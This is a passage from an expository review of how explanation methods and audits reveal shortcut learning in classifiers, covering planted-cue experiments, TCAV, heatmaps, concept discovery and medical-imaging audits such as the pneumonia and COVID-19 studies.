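A radiologist who suspects the hospital tag can paste it onto clean radiographs and see whether the grades change. If she doesn't suspect it, she depends on the explanation to reveal it. It is hard to measure how often explanations reveal unsuspected faults in real models, because nobody has a complete list of those faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault. They alter the training data so that a cue of their choice predicts one class, train a network on the altered data, and confirm that the network relies on the cue. Then they check whether its explanations reveal the cue. They also explain a network that ignores the cue, to see whether the explanations raise false alarms.

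Faults are easy to plant, and ordinary testing can make them look like improvements. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a network that recognises emotions in speech. When the researchers added coughs to only the "happy" recordings, the area under the curve for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Researchers can also control how strongly a network relies on a planted cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the share of dog photographs in a training set that had a coloured square in the corner, from none to all. As the share grew, the networks recognised fewer ships with the square and fewer dogs without it.

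### Tags, stripes and blur

Earlier studies had used explanations to find planted shortcuts, but the people looking for them knew what the shortcuts were. Adebayo and colleagues designed their experiment around a user who doesn't know this. They trained networks to predict a child's stage of growth from hand radiographs (five stages), grade arthritis in knee radiographs (five grades) and recognise ten breeds of dog. The planted signals were a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each signal accompanied a single class, such as the pre-puberty stage for hands or grade 2 for knees.

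To confirm that a network had taken the bait, they counted how often adding the signal switched its answer to the tied class. For a network $f$, a signal $c$ and its class $j$, this spurious score is

$$SC_{c,j}(f) = P\big(f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $x$ is a clean image and $x \oplus c$ the same image with the signal. The gap between faulty networks (above 0.85) and normal ones (below 0.1) makes the comparison clean, but it also leaves out networks that rely on a cue moderately. A network that switched on 40 per cent of images would be dangerous in a hospital, and the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would expose it.

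Adebayo and colleagues then made three comparisons:

- **Known fault.** They explained the faulty network on images with the signal and compared the result with an ideal explanation that points only to the signal.
- **Unknown fault.** They explained the faulty and the normal network on images without the signal. If the explanations look alike, an expert who has never seen the signal gets no warning.
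- **False alarm.** They explained both networks on images with the signal. If the explanations look alike, the normal network appears to rely on something it ignores.

### Concept scores

TCAV was the only global method in the experiment. It scores concepts that the user supplies as example images. For the hand radiographs, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors inspect to judge bone age: three rows of finger joints, the two bones of the forearm, and the wrist. The researchers used 325 images for each concept and repeated the procedure 100 times.

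When the list of concepts included the planted signal, TCAV revealed that the faulty networks relied on the tag and the stripes, but it did not reveal their reliance on the blur. When the list contained only the ordinary clinical concepts, TCAV scores did not distinguish faulty networks from normal ones for any of the three signals.

TCAV tests each concept separately, so a network can score normally for the wrist however much it relies on a tag. The faulty network also still needed the bones to tell the other four stages apart, because only the pre-puberty images had tags. A radiologist who checked the six regions she knew about could therefore have found a reassuring pattern in a network whose predictions nearly always followed the tag.

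However, failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the scores were the same. Adebayo and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions. If it compared only six scores per network, it would be very insensitive, detecting a difference only if one network had at least five more scores below some cut-off than the other. The test also ignores which concept received which score, so swapping the scores of the wrist and a forearm bone wouldn't change the result. A more sensitive comparison might have found some trace of the fault. But an expert with a single network has no version without the fault to compare it with, and a slightly unusual score for the wrist would be unlikely to make her suspect a tag.

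The results for false alarms are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to them than heatmaps are, because the normal networks' scores did not indicate reliance on the planted signals. But their table shows no significant difference between the networks on this measure, which by the measure's definition would suggest false alarms.

### Heatmaps and influential training images

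The experiment also covered four kinds of heatmap, which are local explanations. Adebayo and colleagues scored how similar each heatmap looked to an ideal one, counting 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. On tagged hand radiographs, the faulty network's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81, so an expert would probably have noticed the tag. For the blur, they scored only 0.13 to 0.21.

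Heatmaps can miss blur because it has no outline to highlight. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists other cues they can miss, including an image's scale and colour profile, and adds that they can't highlight the absence of a feature. It would therefore be hard to use heatmaps to detect that a network had learned to treat radiographs without a tag as healthy.

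Even a heatmap that highlights a tag is weak evidence of a fault. The *normal* network ignored the tag, yet its heatmaps for tagged images still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag.

On clean images, three of the four methods gave heatmaps that were only weakly similar between the faulty and the normal network (0.35 to 0.39), which suggests that the explanations did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the heatmaps gave no warning. That conclusion is reasonable if the expert sees only one of the networks. A heatmap of a clean image can't highlight the tag, because the image doesn't contain it.

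The third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on the network's error for a given test image. If the test image had a planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images had it too, so an analyst could discover the fault by choosing a test image with the signal. But analysts also use the share of top-ranked images from the test image's own class as a sign of quality, and this share was higher in the faulty networks. An analyst who relied on it would have trusted a faulty network more than a normal one.

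### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues next asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and the rest also saw one type of explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

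| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty model only when they both knew about the possible signals and had TCAV scores. Those who knew about the signals but saw only predictions still gave it a 4.

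Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know about the signal. The ratings support this if "effective" means that people reject the faulty model, because without any hint, all three groups with explanations gave it a 3, the middle of the scale. But the group without explanations gave it a 4, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. Users of heatmaps and TCAV gave the normal model a 4, so their doubts were at least partly specific to the faulty one. Those who saw training images gave both models a 3 and may simply have become more cautious.

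It would therefore be too strong to say that the explanation had no effect. Whether a one-point shift is useful depends on how the ratings are used. It would help a hospital that runs further tests whenever a reviewer is unsure, but not one that deploys a model unless somebody objects. The measurement is also imprecise, because a median can move by a whole point when only a few people change their answers. And a lower rating doesn't show that anyone noticed the planted signal.

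The participants were not domain experts. About half had trained a machine learning model, and 52 of the 200 had no familiarity with the subject. A radiologist might do better because she knows which parts of an image matter medically, or worse because she has learned over many years to overlook the lettering on radiographs.

### Searching without a list of concepts

One could reply that TCAV failed because somebody had to think of the tag first, and that newer methods find concepts without being given them. *Position* (2025) makes this case for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many directions. It argues that they may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, including spurious correlations.

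Adebayo and colleagues briefly examined one early discovery method, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the images they tried, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur. The method can't show the expert a concept that the segmentation did not isolate.

A more encouraging test comes from sound recordings. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained networks to recognise five kinds of sound. To plant a shortcut, they chose training clips in which the target sound naturally occurred with another one, such as applause with laughter. Their search then had four steps:

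1. Mask short stretches of a clip to find those that most affect the network's output, and silence everything else.
2. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
3. Have a language model condense the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts, leaving out any that also appear in other classes.
4. Keep a concept if at least three of the six sets of descriptions led to it.

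The table shows each network's recall on clips with and without the accompanying sound, and the concepts the search produced. Recall here is the average of two figures: the network's recall for the target sound and its recall for all other sounds together.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
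| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four networks had learned to rely on the accompanying sound as a shortcut, since their recall fell significantly without it. The search clearly identified three of these sounds but reported the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". The dog network did not rely on the clock, and the search correctly did not report one. It also reported none of the accompanying sounds for five networks trained on clips without them.

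These are good results for a method that starts without a list, but the sample is tiny. Three detections out of four are compatible with a true detection rate of 19 to 99 per cent, and no false alarms in six networks with a false-alarm rate of up to about 39 per cent.

The scoring also didn't penalise false alarms, because it checked only whether the expected concept was present. For applause, the network trained on clean clips produced "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise" as well as "applause". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to a burst of clapping mistaken for one, and "beep" to music that the masking had cut short. They regard "crowd noise" as a real, unplanned shortcut, which they could confirm by testing the network on applause without a crowd. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to investigate all three.

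*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports similar results for measurements recorded over time. Its method identified the class with the planted shortcut in 79 per cent of cases and raised no false alarms on unaltered data.

Rates like these determine how much a clean search result should raise an expert's confidence. The radiologist who is 80 per cent confident in a model beforehand would expect 200 of 1,000 such models to be flawed. If a search caught 79 per cent of the flawed models and never flagged a sound one, 42 flawed models would pass along with the 800 sound ones, and a clean result would raise her confidence to 95 per cent. If it caught only 19 per cent, her confidence would rise to 83 per cent. Both figures assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because researchers tend to plant a single strong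 cue that they can describe in a word or two.

### Very long lists and clusters

An alternative to discovering concepts is to test so many that the fault is likely to be among them. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply a procedure like TCAV to the 20,000 most common English words, supplemented by medical terms. A model trained on images and captions judges how well each word fits each image, so nobody has to collect examples. At the usual significance level of 0.05, 20,000 tests would produce about 1,000 significant results by chance, so the researchers divide that level by the number of concepts, which gives 0.0000025 for 20,000 words.

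They tested the method on simple shapes, using eight pairs of features such as red and green or square and circle. For six pairs, the scores correlated well (above 0.6) with the measured effect of changing the feature. The scores for the two position pairs, left or right and top or bottom, showed no significant positive correlation with that effect. In a second test, a feature was negatively correlated with the label in the training data but positively correlated with it in the audit images. The method identified the direction of the feature's effect correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a method that only correlates concepts with outputs.

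This second result matters to a hospital that audits a model with its own images. If most of its pneumonia patients have a certain marker on their X-rays, the marker will correlate with the model's output even if the model ignores it. But in both tests, Janizek and colleagues had planted the feature and could look up its score. They didn't test whether someone could spot an unexpected word in a ranking of 20,000, and they treat high-ranking words as hypotheses to check by editing images.

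Another approach, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), connects similar heatmaps in a graph and divides the graph into clusters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that looking at heatmaps one by one is not enough because many images don't contain the misleading cue, and their heatmaps look fine. If 2 per cent of radiographs had a tag, an expert who looked at 50 heatmaps would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no tagged image. In a demonstration of SpRAy with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and every other digit was white. The heatmaps for the zeros formed two distinct clusters, one for zeros that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

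Delzer and Bender also planted faults in harder image sets, where very few training images broke the link between cue and class. They conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with severe imbalance between groups. The knee data would likely have such an imbalance if nearly all arthritic knees came from the hospital with the tag.

### Recognising and confirming a fault

A discovered concept exposes a fault only if somebody recognises that the concept reflects one. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, point out that a person still has to inspect the directions found by an unsupervised method and decide which ones represent an artefact. They add that methods based on matrix factorisation group activations statistically, so there may be no direction for the artefact. A direction can also mix valid and misleading cues, such as a lesion's colour pattern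 and the patient's skin tone.

Some researchers want to automate this judgement. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) claims to find spurious correlations without human annotation. It defines them as features that a model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in an unbiased environment. Applying that definition requires knowledge of the unbiased environment, which is plentiful for the paper's examples, hummingbirds and freight cars, but may be scarce for a new kind of scan.

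*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents to interpret a classifier that detects collapsed lungs. In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung also has a chest drain. For each direction that a sparse autoencoder finds, an agent looks at the five X-rays on which the direction is strongest and decides what the direction represents. One version of the agent's instructions mentions the drain and another doesn't, much as in the user study by Adebayo and colleagues. However, even the version that omits the drain states that the study is about shortcut learning, so the agent already has reason to suspect a fault, which a radiologist reading a routine summary might not have.

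False alarms matter more as searches widen. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) audited a skin-cancer network for a microscope artefact that had never appeared in its training images, so the artefact's true importance was zero. They used audit images in which the artefact correlated with melanoma to varying degrees. A linear probe, which tests whether a concept can be read from a layer's activations, gave the artefact up to 12 per cent of the total importance. Two scores based on concept activation vectors also stayed well above zero.

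Their own method analyses all the listed concepts together with the diagnosis and divides the variation in a layer's activations among them. It attributed less than 1 per cent of that variation to the unlearned artefact. As they increased the share of melanoma training images containing the planted artefact from zero to 90 per cent, its importance in the network's output rose from about zero to 43 per cent.

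The method also measures how much of the variation in a network's output the listed concepts leave unexplained. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and the person's actual age left about 22 per cent unexplained. A radiologist who had listed only the known signs of arthritis could take a large unexplained share as a warning that her list was incomplete. But Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this share can't show what is missing, and that it may arise only because the network represents a listed concept in a way their linear method can't capture. A missing concept might also be a valid sign of disease that nobody had thought to include.

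Once a search has found a possible shortcut, confirming it is much easier. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, screens each candidate on cases where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. For the knee network, these would be images of healthy knees with a tag. If the network diagnoses arthritis significantly more often in them than in knees without a tag, the tag counts as a probable shortcut. The screen needs enough images of healthy knees with tags. If the data contain none, somebody has to make them by pasting the tag onto images of healthy knees.

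## What has it taken to establish how real models reach their answers?

Unless researchers have planted a fault in a model, nobody knows in advance what an explanation of it should show. An audit (an investigation of how one particular model reaches its outputs) therefore needs another way to check what the explanation suggests. The best-known audits did this differently. For a pneumonia model, researchers relied on knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. For a classifier of horse photographs, they cut a tag out of some images and pasted it into others. For models that detect COVID-19, tests at other hospitals revealed a problem, and explanations then helped to find the cause.

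### A fault that people could read in the model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict whether a pneumonia patient would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one of these models, a set of learned rules that included the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The rule was correct for the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent home patients who needed that care.

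The project's neural networks were more accurate than its logistic regression, with an area under the curve of 0.86 compared with 0.77 on one data set. The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature, but they could not find out whether the networks had learned other patterns like it. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. The project therefore chose logistic regression, a decision Ming and colleagues also describe.

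Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on the records of 14,199 patients, 10.9 per cent of whom had died, from one of the project's data sets. The model consists of 56 graphs, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs. Its area under the curve was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846). One graph again showed asthma lowering the risk of death, and two others showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease. It explains that nobody had noticed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease in the 1990s because the rule-based system, which had exposed the asthma pattern, had not learned rules about them.

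The graphs are the model itself, so nobody had to test whether they represented it faithfully. They show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but explaining why took knowledge of how hospitals treat patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues only suspect that patients with chest pain or lung disease receive earlier and more aggressive care, and they would remove or edit those two graphs only if further investigation supported this. An investigator could compare patients who received similar care. A randomised experiment would be more conclusive, but varying patients' treatment just to collect better data would usually be unethical.

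Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the fault, because those with asthma would also go to intensive care. Caruana (2022) points out in lecture slides that learning these patterns raises the model's accuracy on the test set. He adds that the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, whereas doctors are deciding what care to give.

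Experts also need to know how the data were recorded. No patient in the data has a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 beats per minute. For 91 per cent of patients the recorded value is 0, which means the rate was normal or nobody measured it. The graph for heart rate shows no difference in risk between 40 and 120, so a doctor who didn't know this might conclude that the model treats all these rates as equally safe.

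### Cutting out a cue and pasting it in

Most image classifiers can't be read in this way, so auditors change the image and see how the output responds. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this with a neural network and an older type of classifier, both trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. The researchers computed heatmaps that divide a classifier's score for an image among its pixels. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag that names the source.

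The researchers then cut the tag out of horse photographs. The older classifier's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Cutting out the tag shows that the classifier uses it in photographs that have it, while pasting it in shows that the tag can produce the answer "horse" when there is no horse. An edit may also disturb a classifier in other ways, for instance by leaving an unnatural patch. The neural network was a useful control for this, because its output hardly changed on the same edited photographs.

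The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade in a collection that many researchers used. Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed it in individual heatmaps. They then applied SpRAy, the clustering method that Delzer and Bender later studied, to all the horse photographs. SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide photographs. An auditor who looked only at photographs from the first group would have seen only the expected cue.

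Clustering also helped the researchers find a fault they had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The neural network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of other images. For photographs of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat this as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers confirmed this by padding the images differently, which strongly affected the network's output.

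An auditor who fully understands a strategy may still have to decide whether it is acceptable. The same paper examines a network that plays a pinball video game. Its heatmaps don't highlight the flippers, and watching the games showed that this is because the network nudges the table to keep the ball passing over a high-scoring switch. This earns an unlimited score in the video game, but a real pinball machine would soon detect the tilting and end the turn. Whether the strategy is a fault depends on what the network is for, as with the pneumonia model.

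Investigators can also add a cue to the patient instead of the image. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a test of a skin-cancer system approved for sale in Europe. Surgeons sometimes mark the skin with a violet dye. The investigators compared the system's outputs before and after applying the dye to patients' skin, and found that the system relied partly on the markings. Adding the cue physically avoids artefacts from image editing, but it only works for cues that people can apply safely and easily.

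### Testing COVID-19 models at other hospitals

DeGrave's thesis also includes an audit that appeared as a preprint in September 2020 and in a journal in 2021. Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave and two co-authors trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

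The networks' area under the curve was 0.992 on new images from the same sources as the training data, but 0.76 on images from other hospitals. Since chance is 0.5, they lost nearly half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second collection, in which positive and negative images came from the same region. They expected fewer shortcuts, but the area under the curve fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

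A drop like this can have innocent causes. The new hospitals might, for example, define a positive case differently. One source in this audit consisted largely of images from scientific publications, which probably show obvious disease. Another took its labels from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers therefore counted an image from the second source as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, as it did with simpler models and with nine other types of network.

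These results suggested that the networks relied on shortcuts, but couldn't show which ones. Heatmaps highlighted the lungs in some images, but often also the markers labeling the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use the edges or the diaphragm to assess COVID-19. The researchers also trained a separate system to turn positive images into convincing negative ones and the reverse. It changed the lungs' appearance, as a radiologist would expect, but often also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders.

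To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent. In the positive image, the odds fell by a factor of about 280, but the probability was still 98.8 per cent. The markers clearly affected the network's estimates, but the marker in the positive image did not determine the answer by itself.

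Swapping any two patches might change the output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Almost none had as large an effect as swapping the markers. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image also raised the estimated odds of COVID-19 more than random patches did. The researchers confirmed that the networks use these cues throughout the data by repeating both tests on a random sample of images.

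The researchers removed the markers by cropping every image to its central part and then retrained the networks, but performance at other hospitals did not improve. This is probably because the images contain many redundant shortcuts, so a network that loses one can learn another. An auditor who removes a shortcut should therefore audit the retrained model from the beginning.

#### What an outside test can miss

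Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. In both collections, a larger share of men than women had COVID-19. When the researchers retrained the networks to predict patients' sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, the areas under the curve were at least 0.949, even on images from the other collection. The COVID-19 networks could therefore have scored better than chance on both collections by using sex as a shortcut. DeGrave concludes that good results on outside data are not enough to show that a network relies on signs of disease.

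In the knee example, the network would score highly again at a second hospital that puts the same tag on its arthritic patients' images. An outside test is more informative if the auditor chooses a site where the suspected shortcut is absent or has the opposite relationship to the disease.

Better training data helped more than cropping. The researchers assembled a third collection in which the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as the second collection, but networks trained on it scored 0.80 on outside data instead of 0.70. Their heatmaps showed more weight on the lungs, but still some on shortcuts.

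Several of the original studies had published heatmaps, for one to three images each, without noticing these faults. DeGrave recommends examining a sample large enough to represent the whole population, and adds that this takes a lot of work and may require medical knowledge.

#### Comparing subgroups

If an auditor already suspects a cue and the data record it, she can compare subgroups without editing any images or finding another hospital. The thesis's introduction mentions that such comparisons revealed models that detected a collapsed lung partly by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. The auditor splits patients with a collapsed lung into those with a drain and those without, then calculates the share the model detects in each group. If a model detected 95 per cent of cases with a drain and 60 per cent of those without, for example, it might be relying on the drain.

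The difference could also arise because doctors insert drains mainly for large collapses, which are easier to see. Comparing patients with collapses of similar size would help to separate the two explanations, but each added condition makes the groups smaller. Digitally removing the drain from the same image would avoid this problem, if the edit is convincing. Even if the cause remains uncertain, the subgroup results are useful to a hospital because untreated patients most need a diagnosis.

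### Hiding a cue and retraining

A recent audit in a different field shows why it matters whether auditors retrain a model after removing a cue. Network analysts want to know which application, such as Skype or Netflix, produced a stream of encrypted data. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) examines a widely used data set for this task. Each packet carries port numbers, which direct it to the right program on a computer, and many also carry sequence numbers, which keep the data in order. Modern applications often share ports or change them, so a port is an unreliable sign of the application. But in this data set, 87 per cent of the combinations of ports and protocol occurred with only one application.

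After hiding the internet addresses, which are an obvious shortcut, the researchers trained a neural network on the packets and tested it with and without the port, sequence and acknowledgement numbers. They also trained a simpler model on only the ports and the sequence number.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Network that sees all the numbers | 93.6 |
| The same network with the numbers hidden | 50.2 |
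| Network retrained with the numbers hidden | 91.1 |
| Simpler model that sees only ports and sequence number | 93.3 |

The fall from 93.6 to 50.2 per cent suggests that the original network relied heavily on these numbers. But some of the fall may have occurred because the network had never seen packets without them during training. A fairer test would replace each packet's numbers with those of another packet, so that the values look normal but no longer identify the application.

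The retrained network recovered most of the accuracy, so the rest of the packet contains enough information to identify the application in this data set. That doesn't show how the original network worked. A developer who looked only at the first and third rows might conclude that the numbers hardly mattered, since accuracy was only 2.5 percentage points lower without them.

The retrained network may have shortcuts of its own. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that many studies split packets at random, which puts packets from one connection in both the training and the test data. A network could then score well by recognising the connection. They recommend keeping all the packets from a connection in the same set.

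The simpler model reached 93.3 per cent accuracy, so the shortcut is sufficient for high accuracy on this data set. That result alone doesn't establish that any other model uses the shortcut, but it is a useful warning before anyone trains a complex model. The test takes little compute, since it only requires training a small model on just the suspicious features and measuring how well it does.

A heatmap of a packet highlights certain bytes, but analysts had to supply what those bytes mean, for example that they are a port number. When the researchers averaged the heatmaps for each application, only the first few bytes of the encrypted content consistently mattered. This fits theory, because properly encrypted data should look like random noise. It also agrees with an earlier study by the group, in which a model that saw only the informative part of the content did just as well.

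Auditors can also make the test inputs familiar to the model by including similar ones in its training. Engelmann and colleagues planned to test their retinal network by replacing parts of its images with random noise, so during training they covered between 5 and 40 per cent of some images with noise. When they later kept only the most important 5 per cent of the image, the area under the curve for glaucoma was still above 0.8, compared with 0.918 for the full image. The noise probably disrupted this network less than it would have disrupted one trained without it. However, an auditor who receives a finished model can't take this precaution, because it changes the training.

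They also ran the test in both directions. They first erased regions from the image, beginning with the least important, and then started from a blank image and restored regions in the same order. Restoring regions can reveal information that appears twice. If the optic disc and the edge of the retina both contain signs of glaucoma, erasing only the edge may have no effect, yet the network may do quite well with only the edge.

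### Generated images and dermatologists

Cutting and pasting works for a tag because it has an outline, but many cues in photographs of skin, such as uneven pigment or a pink tint, have none. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues therefore used generated images to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless marks that resemble it. The audit later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

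For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model to make two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. If the malignant version has a darker mole and fewer hairs, the classifier may be responding to these differences. An earlier form of the method could also change attributes that don't affect the classifier's output, which would have misled anyone comparing the images. The researchers therefore trained the generative model to change an attribute only if this moved the output in the intended direction.

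Two dermatologists then independently compared the versions across thousands of images. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words, without a fixed list of cues. The researchers shuffled the pairs and blinded the dermatologists to make them less likely to describe what they thought the classifier should be using.

The most common difference, found in most pairs, was that the mole's pigment was darker in one image, as dermatologists would expect. The classifiers usually treated darker pigment as a sign of melanoma. The exception was ModelDerm, which treated it as a sign of a benign mole in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. ModelDerm had never been trained on such images. A ranking of the differences that left out which diagnosis each one favored would not have revealed this fault.

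Hair, skin texture and a pink tint in the skin around the mole also affected some classifiers, but the same feature often made an image look more malignant to one classifier and less malignant to another. Darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict malignancy. This might mean that they are biased against people with dark skin, or that they respond to poor lighting. The generated images can't show which, because the generator may change skin tone and lighting together. Finding out would require photographs of the same people in different light, or of people with different skin tones in the same light.

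DeGrave and colleagues could test the pink tint directly, because software can shift an image's colour without changing anything else. When they made 20,260 images pinker, one classifier's predictions became more benign and another's more malignant, in line with what the dermatologists had seen in the generated images. For one classifier, the output fell by as much as 0.17. This is strong evidence that the tint, which probably comes from lighting or camera settings, affects the classifiers' predictions. Most of the other cues could not be reliably changed separately, so the evidence for them comes from the generated images and the dermatologists' reading of them.

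How often a cue appeared in the comparisons is only a rough guide to its importance. Dermatologists may overlook a subtle change that has a large effect on the classifier, and the generator may make some changes more easily than others. The method can also miss cues that are rare in the photographs or that people have no words for.

Of the classifiers in the audit, the smartphone app Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers diagnosed real cases more accurately. Agreement with an expert on generated images is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

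#### Cues that might be valid after all

Some of the unexpected cues may be medically useful, so a dermatologist could be wrong to dismiss them as artefacts. Brown spots on the surrounding skin are not in the guidelines for diagnosing melanoma, but they can indicate a patient's age or a history of sun exposure, which raises the risk. Hair may show which part of the body the mole is on.

The audit doesn't establish whether brown spots are a valid cue. Some classifiers treated them as a sign of a benign mole and others as a sign of a malignant one, so at least some are probably misusing the cue even if it is valid. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to test whether brown spots improve predictions of melanoma in new patients when the patient's age and the appearance of the mole are already known. Engelmann and colleagues' heatmaps, similarly, revealed a possible sign of glaucoma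 at the edge of the retina, which also still needs to be confirmed. In both cases the explanation has produced a medical hypothesis, and testing it requires data about patients as well as experiments on the model.

### Controls against chance and hindsight

The random patches in the COVID-19 audit are a control, a comparison that shows what result to expect if the suspected cue has no special role. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether the output changed because of the marker or because the image was edited. Random concepts are the control in TCAV, where they show how high a score can be when the example images have nothing in common. Neither control can separate the suspected cue from something that always appears with it. If every marker is next to a shoulder, a patch that includes both will change the output more than random patches do, even if the network uses only the shoulder.

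An auditor can use a randomised model as a control for the explanation method, by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers and computing the heatmap again. The randomised network has learned nothing about the task, so if the heatmap looks the same as before, it can't be describing what the trained network learned. Engelmann and colleagues note that some popular methods fail this test because they mostly highlight edges in the image. An expert might find such a heatmap convincing, since edges often coincide with the objects she is looking for. Passing the test shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights, so it might still describe the network wrongly.

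Training several copies of a network from different random starting points shows whether a finding applies to more than one copy. In the network traffic audit, five copies averaged 50.2% accuracy with the numbers hidden, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points, so heavy reliance on the numbers is a consistent result of training this kind of network on these data. The heart-rhythm networks that Jennah and colleagues studied were less consistent, and some concepts changed direction from one copy to another.

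Finally, experts need safeguards against justifying a model's predictions after the fact. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes how 14 physicians used a network that classifies heartbeats. The network was right 98.3 per cent of the time overall, but only about 70 per cent of the time for two rare types of heartbeat. When the physicians saw which parts of the signal were important, they often justified wrong predictions, and some abandoned their own correct first impression.

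The physicians could also edit a heartbeat and see how the network's prediction changed. This let them test hypotheses, such as that a small change to the signal should not alter the diagnosis. As with a list of expected cues, an expert should write down what she expects before making the edit. If the network behaves as she expected, she has evidence about that change, but not about changes she didn't think of.

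### Interpretability evidence in system cards

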